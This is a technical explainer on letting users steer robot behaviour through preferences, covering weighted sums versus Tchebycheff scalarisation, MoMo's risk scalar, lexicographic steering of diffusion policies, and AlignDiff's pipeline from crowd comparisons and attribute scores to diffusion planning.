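Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a separate reward for each objective, such as speed and quietness for the walker. A policy's result is then a list of expected returns instead of one number. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, object that engineers who merge the objectives into one reward in advance decide a trade-off that the people affected should decide.

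With several objectives, there is usually no single best policy. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A user who prefers more of each objective should pick a policy on the front, but which one depends on how much she values each objective relative to the others.

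#### The limit of weighted sums

The simplest way for her to choose is to give each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and have the agent maximise the weighted sum. Suppose the walker has three policies. One is fast and loud, with returns of (1, 0) for speed and quietness. Another is slow and silent, with returns of (0, 1), and the third is balanced, with returns of (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If speed has weight w, the fast policy scores w, the silent one scores 1 − w, and the balanced one scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced policy.

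Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, make the same point with the example of a mining company. It can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies all the clients, but no weighted sum of the two minerals would ever make it the best choice. According to *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), most of the recent methods for users with unknown preferences still assumed a weighted sum, and so could not find solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front.

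The agent can get around this if it may choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin each night between the fast and the silent policy gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates (0.4, 0.4). Hayes and colleagues note that mixtures of the policies found with weighted sums can match or beat every other policy on average. But a person who wants a moderately quiet walker every night would get a loud one on half the nights. The field therefore distinguishes scalarised expected returns, where the user's judgement is applied to the average result, from expected scalarised returns, where it is applied to each result before averaging.

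The difference is clear under another scoring method, the Tchebycheff function. It measures how far each objective falls short of its ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and counts only the largest result. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the fast and the silent policies each have a penalty of 0.5, and the balanced policy has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The balanced policy now beats both extremes, as it does for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625. The coin toss has a penalty of 0.25 if the user judges the average, which makes it the best option, and 0.5 if she judges each night, which makes it no better than the extremes.

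#### One network for all weights

Weighted sums also make behaviour jump. If the agent may mix the fast and silent policies, all the mixtures tie at equal weights, but at 0.51 for speed it should always be fast and at 0.49 always silent. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this with a smoothed Tchebycheff function:

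score = −τ log Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ) / τ).

Here fₖ is the return on objective k, Iₖ is its ideal value, wₖ is its weight and τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the score becomes minus the largest weighted shortfall. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues proved that each set of positive weights selects exactly one result on the Pareto front, that each result on the front is best for some weights, and that the selected result shifts gradually as the weights change, provided that no weight gets too close to zero. In the example with almost no smoothing, a weight of 0.6 on speed selects a mixture of 60% fast walking and 40% silent walking, and a weight of 0.5 selects an even split. The proofs concern average results, so they are of little use to someone who judges each night separately.

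Kubo and colleagues then trained single networks that take the weights as input. On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, they ranked six methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results the learned policies dominate. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 4.25 for weighted sums. On average utility across preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, a gap within the margin of error. On eight continuous-control tasks, a simplified version had the best hypervolume rank among three model-based methods and tied for the best among four model-free ones.

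In tests on *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as input, the smoothed function handled hollow fronts better than weighted sums did, but it still had trouble with fronts that were both hollow and in separate pieces.

#### What a weight means to a user

Weights suit a user who always wants more of everything and has to settle for a trade-off. They are awkward for someone who wants a speed of 0.2, because she can only change how much speed counts and see what speed results. Hayes and colleagues warn that results may not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the weight on speed may not double the speed. Roijers and colleagues add that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives, so they propose computing a set of good policies first and letting the user pick one.

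Weights also require a reward for every objective. A reward for speed is easy to define, but one for human likeness would first have to be learned from comparisons. Where such rewards exist, weights can also steer a generative model, as in the diffusion planner MODULI.

### One scalar

Sometimes a preference can be given as a single number. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) lets the user choose a value between 0 and 1 for how much risk a planned route may take. At 0 the route keeps well clear of obstacles, and at 1 it goes directly past them.

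Nobody has to label the training data, because MoMo computes one risk label for each trajectory from the costs of its steps. The cost of a step might, for instance, rise as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. Averaging the costs over all steps would hide the difference between behaviours, because cautious and bold robots both spend much of their time in safe, empty space. Syed and colleagues therefore use the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst steps, here the worst 10%.

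Suppose one robot spends 20 of its 100 steps near an obstacle, at a cost of 0.4 each, and another spends 80 of its 100 steps near one, at a cost of 0.1 each. Their other steps have no cost. Both robots have an average cost of 0.08, but their worst moments average 0.4 and 0.1. MoMo rescales these worst-moment averages so that the most cautious trajectory in the dataset has label 0 and the riskiest has label 1. This works only if riskier trajectories are also more efficient, which Syed and colleagues assume is true of their data.

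#### How the number changes the plan

MoMo plans with learned representations of states instead of a diffusion model. An encoder network turns each state into a short list of numbers, called its representation, so that states that tend to follow one another have similar representations. MoMo uses a matrix to predict from one representation where the agent will be a little later. To plan a route, it solves one system of linear equations to find the points between the start and the goal that best fit these predictions. It then replaces each point with the recorded state whose representation is nearest.

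The risk number affects both the encoder and the prediction matrix. A small network converts it into a scale and a shift for the encoder's hidden units, so a state beside an obstacle can be encoded as close to the goal when the number is high and far from it when the number is low. The prediction matrix is the sum of a shared matrix and a small correction that depends on the risk number. For a four-legged robot with representations of 24 numbers, this correction has 96 adjustable entries, while a separate full matrix for each risk level would have 576.

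Adding the risk number to the state would be easier, but the encoder learns to match states from the same trajectory, and these always share a risk number. It could therefore match them by that number alone and learn little about how the robot moves.

#### Results in six environments

Syed and colleagues trained MoMo on trajectories collected at three or four levels of risk in each environment, then asked it for plans at risk levels across the whole range from 0 to 1. They measured the rank correlation between the requested level and the cost of the planned points, where 1 means that a higher request always gave a higher-cost plan.

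| Environment | What counts as risk | Recorded trajectories | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, four obstacles | Closeness to obstacles | 16,557 | 0.99 |
| Point robot, open map | A field of costly areas | 51,626 | 0.99 |
| Point robot, indoor scene | Closeness to obstacles | 29,488 | 0.91 |
| Drone circling a safe central column | Distance from the column | 7,200 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot, indoor scene | Closeness to obstacles | 20,186 | 0.82 |
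| Robot arm moving a cube past a divider | Low clearance above the divider | 63,000 | 1.00 |

The label for the arm came from the gripper's greatest height instead of the worst moments, which shows that the method can work with another measure. Plain state augmentation was less reliable. It sometimes produced a higher correlation, as on the four-legged robot (0.87 for one version), but its planned points fitted the recorded movements much worse than MoMo's.

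A high rank correlation shows that raising the requested risk makes plans riskier, but not that a request for 0.3 produces a plan whose own risk label would be 0.3. Syed and colleagues also computed these costs on planned points, which a robot still has to follow. If the recorded states are sparse, replacing a safe planned point with its nearest recorded neighbour can produce an unsafe one.

A single number suits safety margins, where most people understand the scale and agree on its direction. It cannot express the night-time request, which lowers two attributes and leaves three unspecified. Users also can't use it to request caution near the stairs and speed in the hall, because the number applies to the whole plan.

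### A ranked list of requirements

Some preferences should always take priority over others. A delivery robot, for example, should keep off the lawn unless the alternative is a curb it cannot climb. A weighted sum of penalties can't guarantee this order, because a long enough stretch of lawn will always outweigh the curb. If the penalty is 50 for the curb and 1 for each metre of lawn, the robot will take a 20-metre detour over grass to avoid the curb, but it will drive at the curb when the detour is 60 metres long. A larger penalty for the curb only increases the length of detour at which this happens.

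Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, build the order of preferences directly into sampling from a pretrained diffusion or flow-matching policy, whose weights stay frozen. Whoever deploys the robot writes a cost function for each requirement and ranks the costs. The ranking is lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked cost matters only where the higher-ranked ones tie.

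#### Steering the samples

The policy generates 16 candidate trajectories, and the software then adjusts each one in small steps. Call the cost with higher priority g (can the robot drive here?) and the one with lower priority f (is this lawn?). The gradient of a cost, written ∇f or ∇g, is the direction of change that increases it fastest, so moving against ∇f reduces the time spent on the lawn. This can also make g worse. Jia and How therefore move against a corrected direction:

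d = ∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0).

φ is the rate at which g must fall. It is the smaller of αg and β‖∇g‖², where α and β are constants, so g must fall quickly when it is high, but only slowly when a small change to the trajectory could hardly lower it. If moving against ∇f already reduces g fast enough, λ is zero and no correction is made. Otherwise, λ adds the smallest correction that reduces g at the required rate.

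For example, let ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−0.5, 1), g = 0.25 and α = β = 1. Moving against ∇f alone would raise g, because ∇f·∇g = −0.5. The required rate φ is 0.25, so λ = (0.25 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.6 and d = (0.7, 0.6). A small step against d lowers g at the required rate of 0.25 and lowers f, the lawn cost, at a rate of 0.7 instead of 1. The protection holds only for small steps, because a gradient describes a cost only near the current point.

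The software then chooses among the adjusted candidates in the same order. It keeps those whose feasibility cost is close to the lowest, then those among them with nearly the lowest lawn cost, and then those that make the most progress towards the goal. If the policy has its own estimate of which candidate is best, the software uses it to break any remaining ties. Once the feasibility check removes a trajectory, the software can't choose it, even if it avoids the lawn.

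#### Results against weighted sums

Jia and How ran a delivery robot through 60 journeys in a simulated town, three times for each method. They tuned the weighted sums on seven of the journeys and ran the three best settings on all 60.

| Method | Journeys completed, of 60 | Metres on lawn per journey | Journeys without lawn | Failures at steps too high to climb | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
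| Frozen policy alone | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Ordered selection, no steering | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums, three settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Steering and ordered selection | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The ranked method did clearly better on every measure except distance, where its routes were about nine metres longer. Most of its gain came from steering. Selection alone helped less because it can only choose among routes that the frozen policy generates.

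The advantage largely disappeared when the costs stayed on a similar scale. On eight tabletop tasks with the π0 model of Black and colleagues, steering raised success from 72% to 81%. A tuned weighted sum reached 78% and kept the carried object away from other items equally well. Jia and How do not claim their method is better on these tasks.

Their next experiment shows that the order still helps in such a case. A robot arm had to push a rod through chosen gaps between six obstacles. The ranked method succeeded every time for any α from 0.1 to 1,000, whereas the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1. Smaller weights led to collisions, and larger ones made the arm ignore the requested gaps. When Jia and How increased the steering strength, the best weight changed, but the same α still worked.

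They also tried three levels in a toy task, with walls ranked first, lawn second and path length third. Two thirds of the frozen policy's paths cut into a wall, and none of the steered ones did. Only five of the 20 weighted-sum settings avoided the walls entirely. The best of these used weights of 30 for walls and 3 for lawn, and matched the ranked method. When the lawn weight was raised to 10, 189 of 200 paths hit a wall.

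However, the method is local. In three of the 180 delivery journeys, it led the robot into an area where the cost function was low at the time, but the area was a dead end because the only way to the goal was back over a curb the robot could not climb. The ranking also needs cost functions that software can compute and differentiate, and these are harder to write for matters of taste than for preferences about lawns.

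### Learned codes, words and mixtures of forms

All the forms described so far need somebody to name the axes. Guan and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method that looks for separate factors of variation in unlabelled clips. It grouped similar-looking clips but did not order them meaningfully, so they concluded that attributes need human labels. A learned code, which a network infers from a user's own choices, can represent a taste that nobody has named, but the user can't read the code or set it by hand. Users can name the axes themselves in words if a pretrained model has linked those words to movements. Guan and colleagues tried a modest version of this by giving their networks the attribute's name as text instead of its position in a list, and RBA-Global worked about as well on most tasks.

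Named attributes fit the couple with the walker best. Speed, stride length and torso height are easy to name, and the night-time request sets low targets instead of a trade-off. But the mask treats every attribute it leaves on as equally binding, so it can't express that staying upright matters more than any of them. Ranked steering could add this priority, because it changes the samples without changing the trained model. An attribute strength model is also a differentiable function of a trajectory, so a team could in principle rank human likeness below a cost function that penalises falling. Jia and How tested ranked steering only with hand-written cost functions and with policies that took no attribute targets, so the combination would need its own test.

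## Collecting comparisons and learning to score behaviour

Before an agent can learn to walk as requested, every recorded clip of walking needs a score for speed, torso height and each of the other attributes. To produce these scores, AlignDiff has people compare pairs of clips, then trains a network, the attribute strength model, to give scores that fit their answers.

### What the workers did

Dong and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers and had each compare 120 pairs of clips. The resulting 12,000 labels were split evenly among three simulated robots: the walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid that moves in three dimensions. Each clip lasted 100 time steps, or about three seconds. For each attribute, workers chose the clip that showed it more strongly or marked the two as equal. Each walker label therefore contains five answers, so a worker could rate the left clip as faster but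 less human.

The instructions define speed as the distance covered to the right and torso height as the average over the clip. They tell workers to choose "equal" when they can't see which torso is higher. An "equal" label can therefore mean either that the two clips match or that the worker couldn't tell, and training treats both cases alike. Christiano and colleagues instead discarded pairs that a judge could not compare.

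The quality of the labels depends heavily on the instructions. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which describes a platform for collecting human feedback on agents, compared crowd labels with experts' labels for a simulated left turn in traffic. Workers who saw five worked examples agreed with the experts more often than workers who read only the task description. Agreement reached 98% when the team also checked workers against a small set of expert answers and discarded labels that fell below a threshold. I would use such a filter for comparisons of speed, which have a right answer, but for human likeness it would mostly select workers who share the experts' taste.

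### From answers to scores

The model gives each clip one score per attribute. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two clips' scores into a probability, and the training penalty for a pair adds up the attributes:

penalty = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)].

Pᵢ is the predicted probability that people see more of attribute i in the first clip. The answer yᵢ is 1 if the worker chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second and 0.5 if she chose "equal".

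Suppose the model scores the first clip 0.5 higher on speed and gives both clips the same score for torso height. The worker says that the first clip is faster and that the heights are equal. The speed term is 0.47, as in the earlier example with the same gap. The height term is 0.69 because P = 0.5, so the two terms add up to 1.17. The other three attributes add their own terms.

Training can't remove the 0.69, which is the lowest possible penalty for an "equal" answer. If the model had scored the two heights 0.5 apart, the penalty would have been 0.72, only slightly more, so "equal" answers pull nearby scores together gently. The total penalty also depends on how often workers chose "equal", so it is a poor way to compare models trained on different sets of labels.

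### Why the model takes in whole clips

The 2017 scheme adds up rewards for single time steps. This sum stays the same if the steps change order, so it can't reflect how one step relates to the next. For example, a walker with its left foot in front may be taking a normal stride or dragging its right leg, and only the later steps show which.

Stride length has a similar problem because the workers' instructions define it as the largest distance between the feet. Suppose the feet are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 apart at three moments of one clip, and 0.5 apart at all three moments of another. The first clip has the longer stride, but its distances add up to 1.2, less than the second clip's 1.5.

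Dong and colleagues therefore use a transformer encoder, a network in which the representation of each time step can draw on all the others, including later ones. Its input is the clip's sequence of states, which can have any length, plus one extra learned entry that belongs to no time step. The network gathers information about the whole clip at this extra position, and a final layer converts it into the list of scores. The team trains three of these networks and averages their outputs.

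### From scores to strengths

The averaged scores have no fixed range. To get strengths between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues find the lowest and highest score for each attribute in the robot's dataset and rescale:

strength = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If speed scores in the recordings run from −3 to 5, a clip that scores 1 has a strength of 0.5.

A strength of 0 therefore means the weakest showing of an attribute in this dataset, and 1 means the strongest. Neither is a physical limit. If a team adds recordings from a faster policy, with scores up to 7, the clip that used to have strength 1 drops to 0.8, even if the network stays the same. A user's saved setting of 0.9 then corresponds to a faster walk than before. A single outlier can distort the scale more. If one clip scores 13, the former top clip falls to 0.5, and all ordinary walking is squeezed into the lower half of the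 scale.

Equal differences in strength mean that people can tell the clips apart equally reliably, so a strength of 0.5 does not mean half the top speed. If scores range from −3 to 5, a difference of 0.1 in strength is a score difference of 0.8, and the model predicts that about 69% of answers would favour the faster clip. For leg preference, 0.5 means a normal gait only if the strongest left and right preferences in the data have scores equally far from that of a normal gait. This seems to have been true for the walker, which alternated its legs at 0.5.

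The team then cuts the recordings into pieces of fixed length and uses the model to label each one. The hopper's and humanoid's pieces have 100 steps, like the clips the workers saw. The walker's have only 32, about one second, so the model scores much shorter clips than the workers compared. The planner trains on these labelled pieces. Dong and colleagues have released the recordings, the human feedback and pretrained models, so others can study these three robots without hiring workers.

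### How many labels it takes

To see how accuracy depends on the number of labels, Dong and colleagues set aside 800 of the walker's 4,000 human labels for testing and trained the model on all or part of the rest. The table shows the percentage of test labels that the model predicted correctly.

| Training labels | Speed | Torso height | Stride length | Leg preference | Human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
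| 3,200 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
| 1,600 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 84.2 |
| 800 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 79.3 |

These figures are the best each model reached on the test labels at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance. For four of the attributes, 800 labels did as well as 3,200. Human likeness gained eight points and was still improving at the end, so 4,000 labels may be too few for it. Three workers who labelled the same clips also agreed least on this attribute.

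For the hopper, the team measured how the number of labels affected the finished agent, using a score for how closely its behaviour matched the requests. The score was 0.628 with 10,000 labels, 0.621 with 2,000 and 0.526 with 500. The first two differ by less than the variation between training runs, but the score with 500 labels is 16% lower than with 10,000.

This is encouraging, but a new project will probably need more labels. The hopper has only two attributes, speed and jump height, and a script produced the labels for this test from measured quantities. Real workers make mistakes, and attributes like human likeness need more examples. I would treat 2,000 labels as a minimum.

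Fewer labels may be needed if a network first learns how the body moves. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained a network on the agent's own unlabelled experience before fitting a reward to preferences. With 50 labels, their method matched existing methods that used 500 on three simulated walking and running tasks. An attribute strength model could plausibly benefit in the same way, since millions of unlabelled time steps are also available for training it.

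### When a definition contains a second criterion

The workers' definition of stride length also requires them to mark a walker's stride as weaker if the walker falls, shakes or stands unsteadily. They must therefore say that a walker that collapses with its legs wide apart has the shorter stride, even though its feet are the farthest apart.

The rule keeps sprawling falls out of the long strides, but it also lets a low strength mean either neat short steps or a fall. The woman who asks for a stride length of 0.2 at night wants the short steps, but the training data may contain both under that number.

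The same rule in the definition of human likeness has a visible effect. When Dong and colleagues set the humanoid's human likeness to 0.9, it walked on two legs, but at 0.1 it collapsed and convulsed. That may accurately reflect the least human movement in the data, but a user who wants a stiff, robotic walk would not expect it.

Accuracy on held-out labels can't reveal a second criterion in an attribute's definition, because the test labels follow the same definition. For stride length, a team can plot the strengths against the distance between the feet reported by the simulator. Strength should rise with distance if distance is the only criterion, so a group of clips with feet far apart but low strengths suggests a second one. Human likeness has no such measurement, so someone has to watch the lowest-scoring clips.

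The model's accuracy on stride length also stayed near 83% no matter how many labels it had. Workers may have weighed the two criteria differently, or strides may be harder to judge by eye than speed. The simplest remedy is to make stability a separate attribute, so that a user can ask for both short steps and a steady walk. The definition of stride length should then stay the same throughout the project. The people who later judged the finished walker read a description of stride length that did not mention falling.

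### When the model relies on the wrong feature

An attribute strength model can also predict people's answers correctly for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in ordinary reward learning. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, checked them on unseen pairs, and trained a policy on each learned reward. As a baseline, they trained other policies on the true reward, which had generated the labels.

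| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaches a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Robot feeds a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Robot scratches an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth, but past the mouth the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

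The learned rewards also scored these failed policies above the good ones. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The fault therefore lay in the reward, not the policy training. A useful test of any learned score is whether it rates a trained agent's strange behaviour above behaviour that people know to be good.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of the policies' performance. Tien and colleagues found that noisy labels sharply reduced performance while accuracy stayed high, and a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the true reward also depends on the misleading input there.

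AlignDiff is less exposed to this failure than a policy that maximizes a reward, because it requests a strength that occurs in the dataset and its planner generates plans that resemble the recordings. Features that are correlated in the recordings are still a risk. The walker's target speeds and heights were drawn at random, which should keep speed and height from being correlated, but nobody set its stride length. If the fast policies all took long strides, the model could judge speed by stride length and still be right about every pair. A user who asked for quick, short steps would then not get them.

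Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot arm has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube is always red. An ordinary reward network identified the better clip 98% of the time on pairs like those in training, but only 54% of the time after the team swapped the colours. When the network worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

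The ReCouPLe method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents clips. The method then splits each clip's reward into a part along this direction and a remainder. Suppose the preferred clip leads by 1 on the first part and by 1.5 on the remainder. Ordinary training would fit the choice using the full gap of 2.5. The stricter version of ReCouPLe uses only the gap of 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, and adds a penalty on the square of 1.5 to push the two clips' remainders together.

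With the colours swapped, the stricter version picked the right clip 82% of the time when the network learned two tasks together. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and it reached 91% with twice as many comparisons. But a script wrote all the labels and reasons, and its reasons were always correct, whereas people will sometimes give wrong or vague ones.

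AlignDiff's workers already give a kind of reason, because each answer concerns one named attribute, but a model that judges by stride could still match their answers about speed. Hwang and colleagues also included the words "larger cube" in the task description, and the ordinary network still relied on colour. The team can test for this by finding clips in which speed and stride don't rise together, such as fast walking with short steps and slow walking with long ones, and checking the model's answers on those pairs. If the recordings contain no such clips, more labels won't help, and the team has to record more varied walking.

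### Scripted labels and people's labels

A scripted labeller is a program that compares two clips by a hand-written reward or measurement and picks the one that scores higher. Most results in this field depend on such programs because they are free and repeatable. Tien and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues used them in their experiments, as did Kim and colleagues in their tests of PREC. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used them for all its main experiments and tried crowd labels only in an appendix.

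*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd labels with scripted ones on a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. In the first round, the crowd's labels matched the script's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The script never labelled a pair as a tie, whereas the crowd often did.

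Early in training, when the walker mostly flailed, the crowd's labels produced better policies than scripted labels. After the first round, the walking policy trained on the crowd's labels reached 87% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the true reward, compared with 69% for scripted labels. Scripted labels did better later in training, when the standing policy averaged 96% with them and 61% with the crowd's. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the clips all look close to the goal.

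This test favours the script, though, because the same reward produced the scripted labels and measured performance. If people prefer a slightly different way of standing, a policy that follows them loses points. Cleaning the data can also hurt performance. For standing and walking, training only on the pairs with the highest crowd agreement did worse than training on random pairs.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found an even larger gap when they taught a small drone to fly loops. One person compared 1,000 pairs of clips. Leaving out ties, the hand-written reward agreed with this person on only 60.7% of pairs, not much above the 50% expected by chance, even though the same person had written the reward. The reward favours movement around a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the plane of the loop. A viewer judges the manoeuvre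 as a whole and can't see the commands.

The software chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so the figure probably exaggerates the disagreement on ordinary pairs. Merk and colleagues also had only one annotator, so they couldn't tell how consistent people are with one another. Still, the policy that learned from these human labels flew the loops on a real drone.

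The effect on standard benchmarks is often smaller. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference came from two walking-robot datasets, and the score on one of them fell from 108 to 91.

The choice of network can matter more than the source of the labels. On another walking dataset, *Uni-RLHF* reports that one learning algorithm scored 26 with crowd labels and a simple reward network, but 84 with the same labels and a transformer. With scripted labels, it scored 86 with the simple network and 80 with the transformer, so testing only the simple network would have made the crowd labels look like the problem.

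For AlignDiff's concrete attributes, scripted and human labels mostly agree. Dong and colleagues found that workers' labels for the walker matched the simulator's measurements on 86% of pairs for speed and 84% for torso height. Without the pairs that workers had called equal, agreement rose to 97% and 98%. A team with few labels could therefore let the simulator judge speed and torso height and have its workers judge only human likeness. However, people who watched the finished walker could tell its low, middle and high settings apart more reliably when it had learned from human labels than from simulator labels.

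## Training a diffusion planner on the scores and running it

After scoring, each piece of the recordings is paired with a list of strengths, much as a picture in an image dataset is paired with a caption. AlignDiff's third step trains a diffusion model on these pairs, and its fourth step uses the model to plan the walker's movements.

### Encoding the strengths and the mask

The model's input must distinguish a target strength of 0 from a masked attribute. For speed, a strength of 0 means the slowest walk in the dataset, while a mask means that any speed is acceptable. The simplest encoding, multiplying the target strengths by the mask, would give the network 0 in both cases.

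Dong and colleagues therefore apply the mask at a later stage. They divide each attribute's range into V equal levels and give every level of every attribute its own number, called a token:

token = ⌊clip(v, 0, 1 − δ) × V⌋ + (i − 1) × V.

Here v is the strength, i is the attribute's position in the list, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With 100 levels, a strength of 0.437 on the second attribute becomes 43 + 100 = 143. The walker's five attributes use tokens 0 to 499. The clip function lowers a strength of exactly 1 by a tiny amount δ. Without it, a strength of 1 on the second attribute would get token 200, the token for a strength of 0 on the third.

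The network looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and multiplies it by the attribute's mask value. A masked attribute becomes a list of zeros, while an attribute with a strength of 0 keeps its token's embedding. A self-attention layer and a linear layer then combine the five lists into the condition for the diffusion model.

When Dong and colleagues replaced this encoder with a plain network that received zeros for unwanted attributes, the walker's score for matching requests fell from 0.621 to 0.544. The plain version's scores varied by about 0.08 between training runs, about as much as the drop, so the experiment supports the encoder only weakly. A better reason to use the encoder is that 0 would otherwise have two meanings.

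The number of levels had only a small effect on the hopper's score, which was 0.597 with 10 levels, 0.626 with 50 and 0.628 with 100. With 10 levels, requests for 0.20 and 0.29 fall in the same level. With 50, each level is 0.02 wide, and only about a tenth of the hopper's trials came that close to the target anyway.

### Training the noise predictor

Training follows the standard diffusion procedure, with 200 noise levels. Each round draws a random mask that keeps each attribute with probability p, and the network ε_φ receives this mask and the piece's strengths along with the noisy piece. The loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_φ(x_t, t, v, m)‖², where ε is the noise, x_t the noisy piece, t the noise level, v the strengths and m the mask.

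The random masks train the network on every combination of wanted and unwanted attributes, 32 in the walker's case. The all-zero mask also produces the unconditioned prediction that classifier-free guidance needs, so a second network isn't necessary. How often this mask comes up depends on p and on the number of attributes. With five attributes, it comes up in 3% of training rounds if p is 0.5, but in only 0.03% if p is 0.8. Ho and Salimans directly chose how often to blank out the whole condition, and a team with many attributes could do the same by adding some all-zero masks.

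The network is a diffusion transformer, a design from image generation. Most earlier planners used a U-Net, which processes a plan through small sliding windows. Dong and colleagues wanted a network that could relate distant time steps, as their attribute strength model does. The network has 12 layers for the walker and trains for 500,000 rounds on 32 pieces at a time.

Later experiments support the choice of a transformer. Lu and colleagues found that a transformer beat a U-Net of similar size on eight of nine tasks. In a simulated kitchen, their transformer linked time steps about 25 apart. One layer was enough only for the simplest task, but adding more layers did not always help. These tasks rewarded reaching goals rather than moving in a particular style, but walking in a particular style should require links between distant time steps at least as much.

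### From a request to an action

To choose one action, the software does the following:

1. Read the current state and fill several candidate plans with random noise.
2. Write the current state into the first position of every plan, because it is already known.
3. Run the network with the request and with the all-zero mask, combine the two predictions with a guidance weight of 1.5, and remove some noise.
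4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans are clean, which takes ten passes for the walker and 20 for the humanoid.
5. Score each plan with the attribute strength model and keep the one closest to the request.
6. Carry out the plan's first action, observe the new state and start again.

Dong and colleagues train with 200 noise levels but need only ten passes to generate a plan, because they use a sampler called DDIM that skips levels. In each pass, the sampler estimates the finished plan from the predicted noise, then mixes that noise back in, in the amount set by the next noise level. In the earlier example, a predicted noise of −0.5 and a noisy speed of 0.5 gave an estimated original speed of 1.0. If the next level multiplies the original by 0.96 and the noise by 0.28, the new speed is 0.96 × 1.0 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.82. The network then predicts the noise again from 0.82, which can correct errors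 in its first estimate.

The distance between a plan and the request is

distance = Σᵢ mᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the strength that the attribute strength model gives the plan. For the night-time request, with speed and stride length both at 0.2, a plan that scores 0.25 and 0.30 has a distance of 0.0125, and a plan that scores 0.60 and 0.70 has a distance of 0.41. Torso height doesn't count because its mask value is 0. Dong and colleagues write in their text that the software should "maximize" this quantity, which would select the worst plan. This is a mistake, and their pseudocode correctly takes the minimum.

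Squaring also pushes the agent towards several small errors rather than one large one. Two errors of 0.1 give a distance of 0.02, while a single error of 0.18 gives 0.032. Dong and colleagues state their overall goal as minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which would favour the single error because the total is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the two smaller errors.

The same model labels the training data and picks the plan, so its errors affect both steps. If it gives long strides high speed scores even when the movement is slow, the planner learns from the wrong labels, and the selection step then favours long strides again.

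#### Typed instructions

Users can also change the request by typing. Dong and colleagues store a list of example sentences, such as "Please run faster", each labelled with an attribute and whether to increase or decrease it. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns similar sentences into similar lists of numbers, finds the stored sentence nearest to what the user typed. The software then moves that attribute's strength halfway to 1 for an increase, or halves it for a decrease.

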